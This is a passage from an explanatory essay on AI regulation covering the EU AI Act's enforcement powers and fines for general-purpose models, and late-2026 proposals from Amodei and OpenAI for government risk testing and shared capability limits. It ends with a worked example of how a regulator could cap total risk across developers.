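The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is far harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million. Developers can sign the EU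 code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign must give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria, but the code leaves each developer to define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable.

At the end of November 2026, the heads of two leading companies asked for stronger rules. One of them, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. According to Mynavi News, he proposes legislation that would require developers at or near the frontier to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it. A government body, or testers it had authorised, would examine the models, and the authorities could block release, internal use or further training if the risk to society was unacceptable. Independent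 evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they had followed the rules.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability limits on the same day, partly to keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones.

Both proposals address the weakness in the argument from rivals' models. A regulator with power over every developer could limit total risk and decide how much each company may add, which no company can do for the others. In the example with a limit of 120 deaths, it could order all the companies to strengthen their safeguards until the total fell from 160 to 120, instead of blocking only the newest model. It would still have little control over open-weight models that developers in other countries had already published. The risk from those models would count toward the same limit,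 so the companies it could regulate would be allowed to add less.
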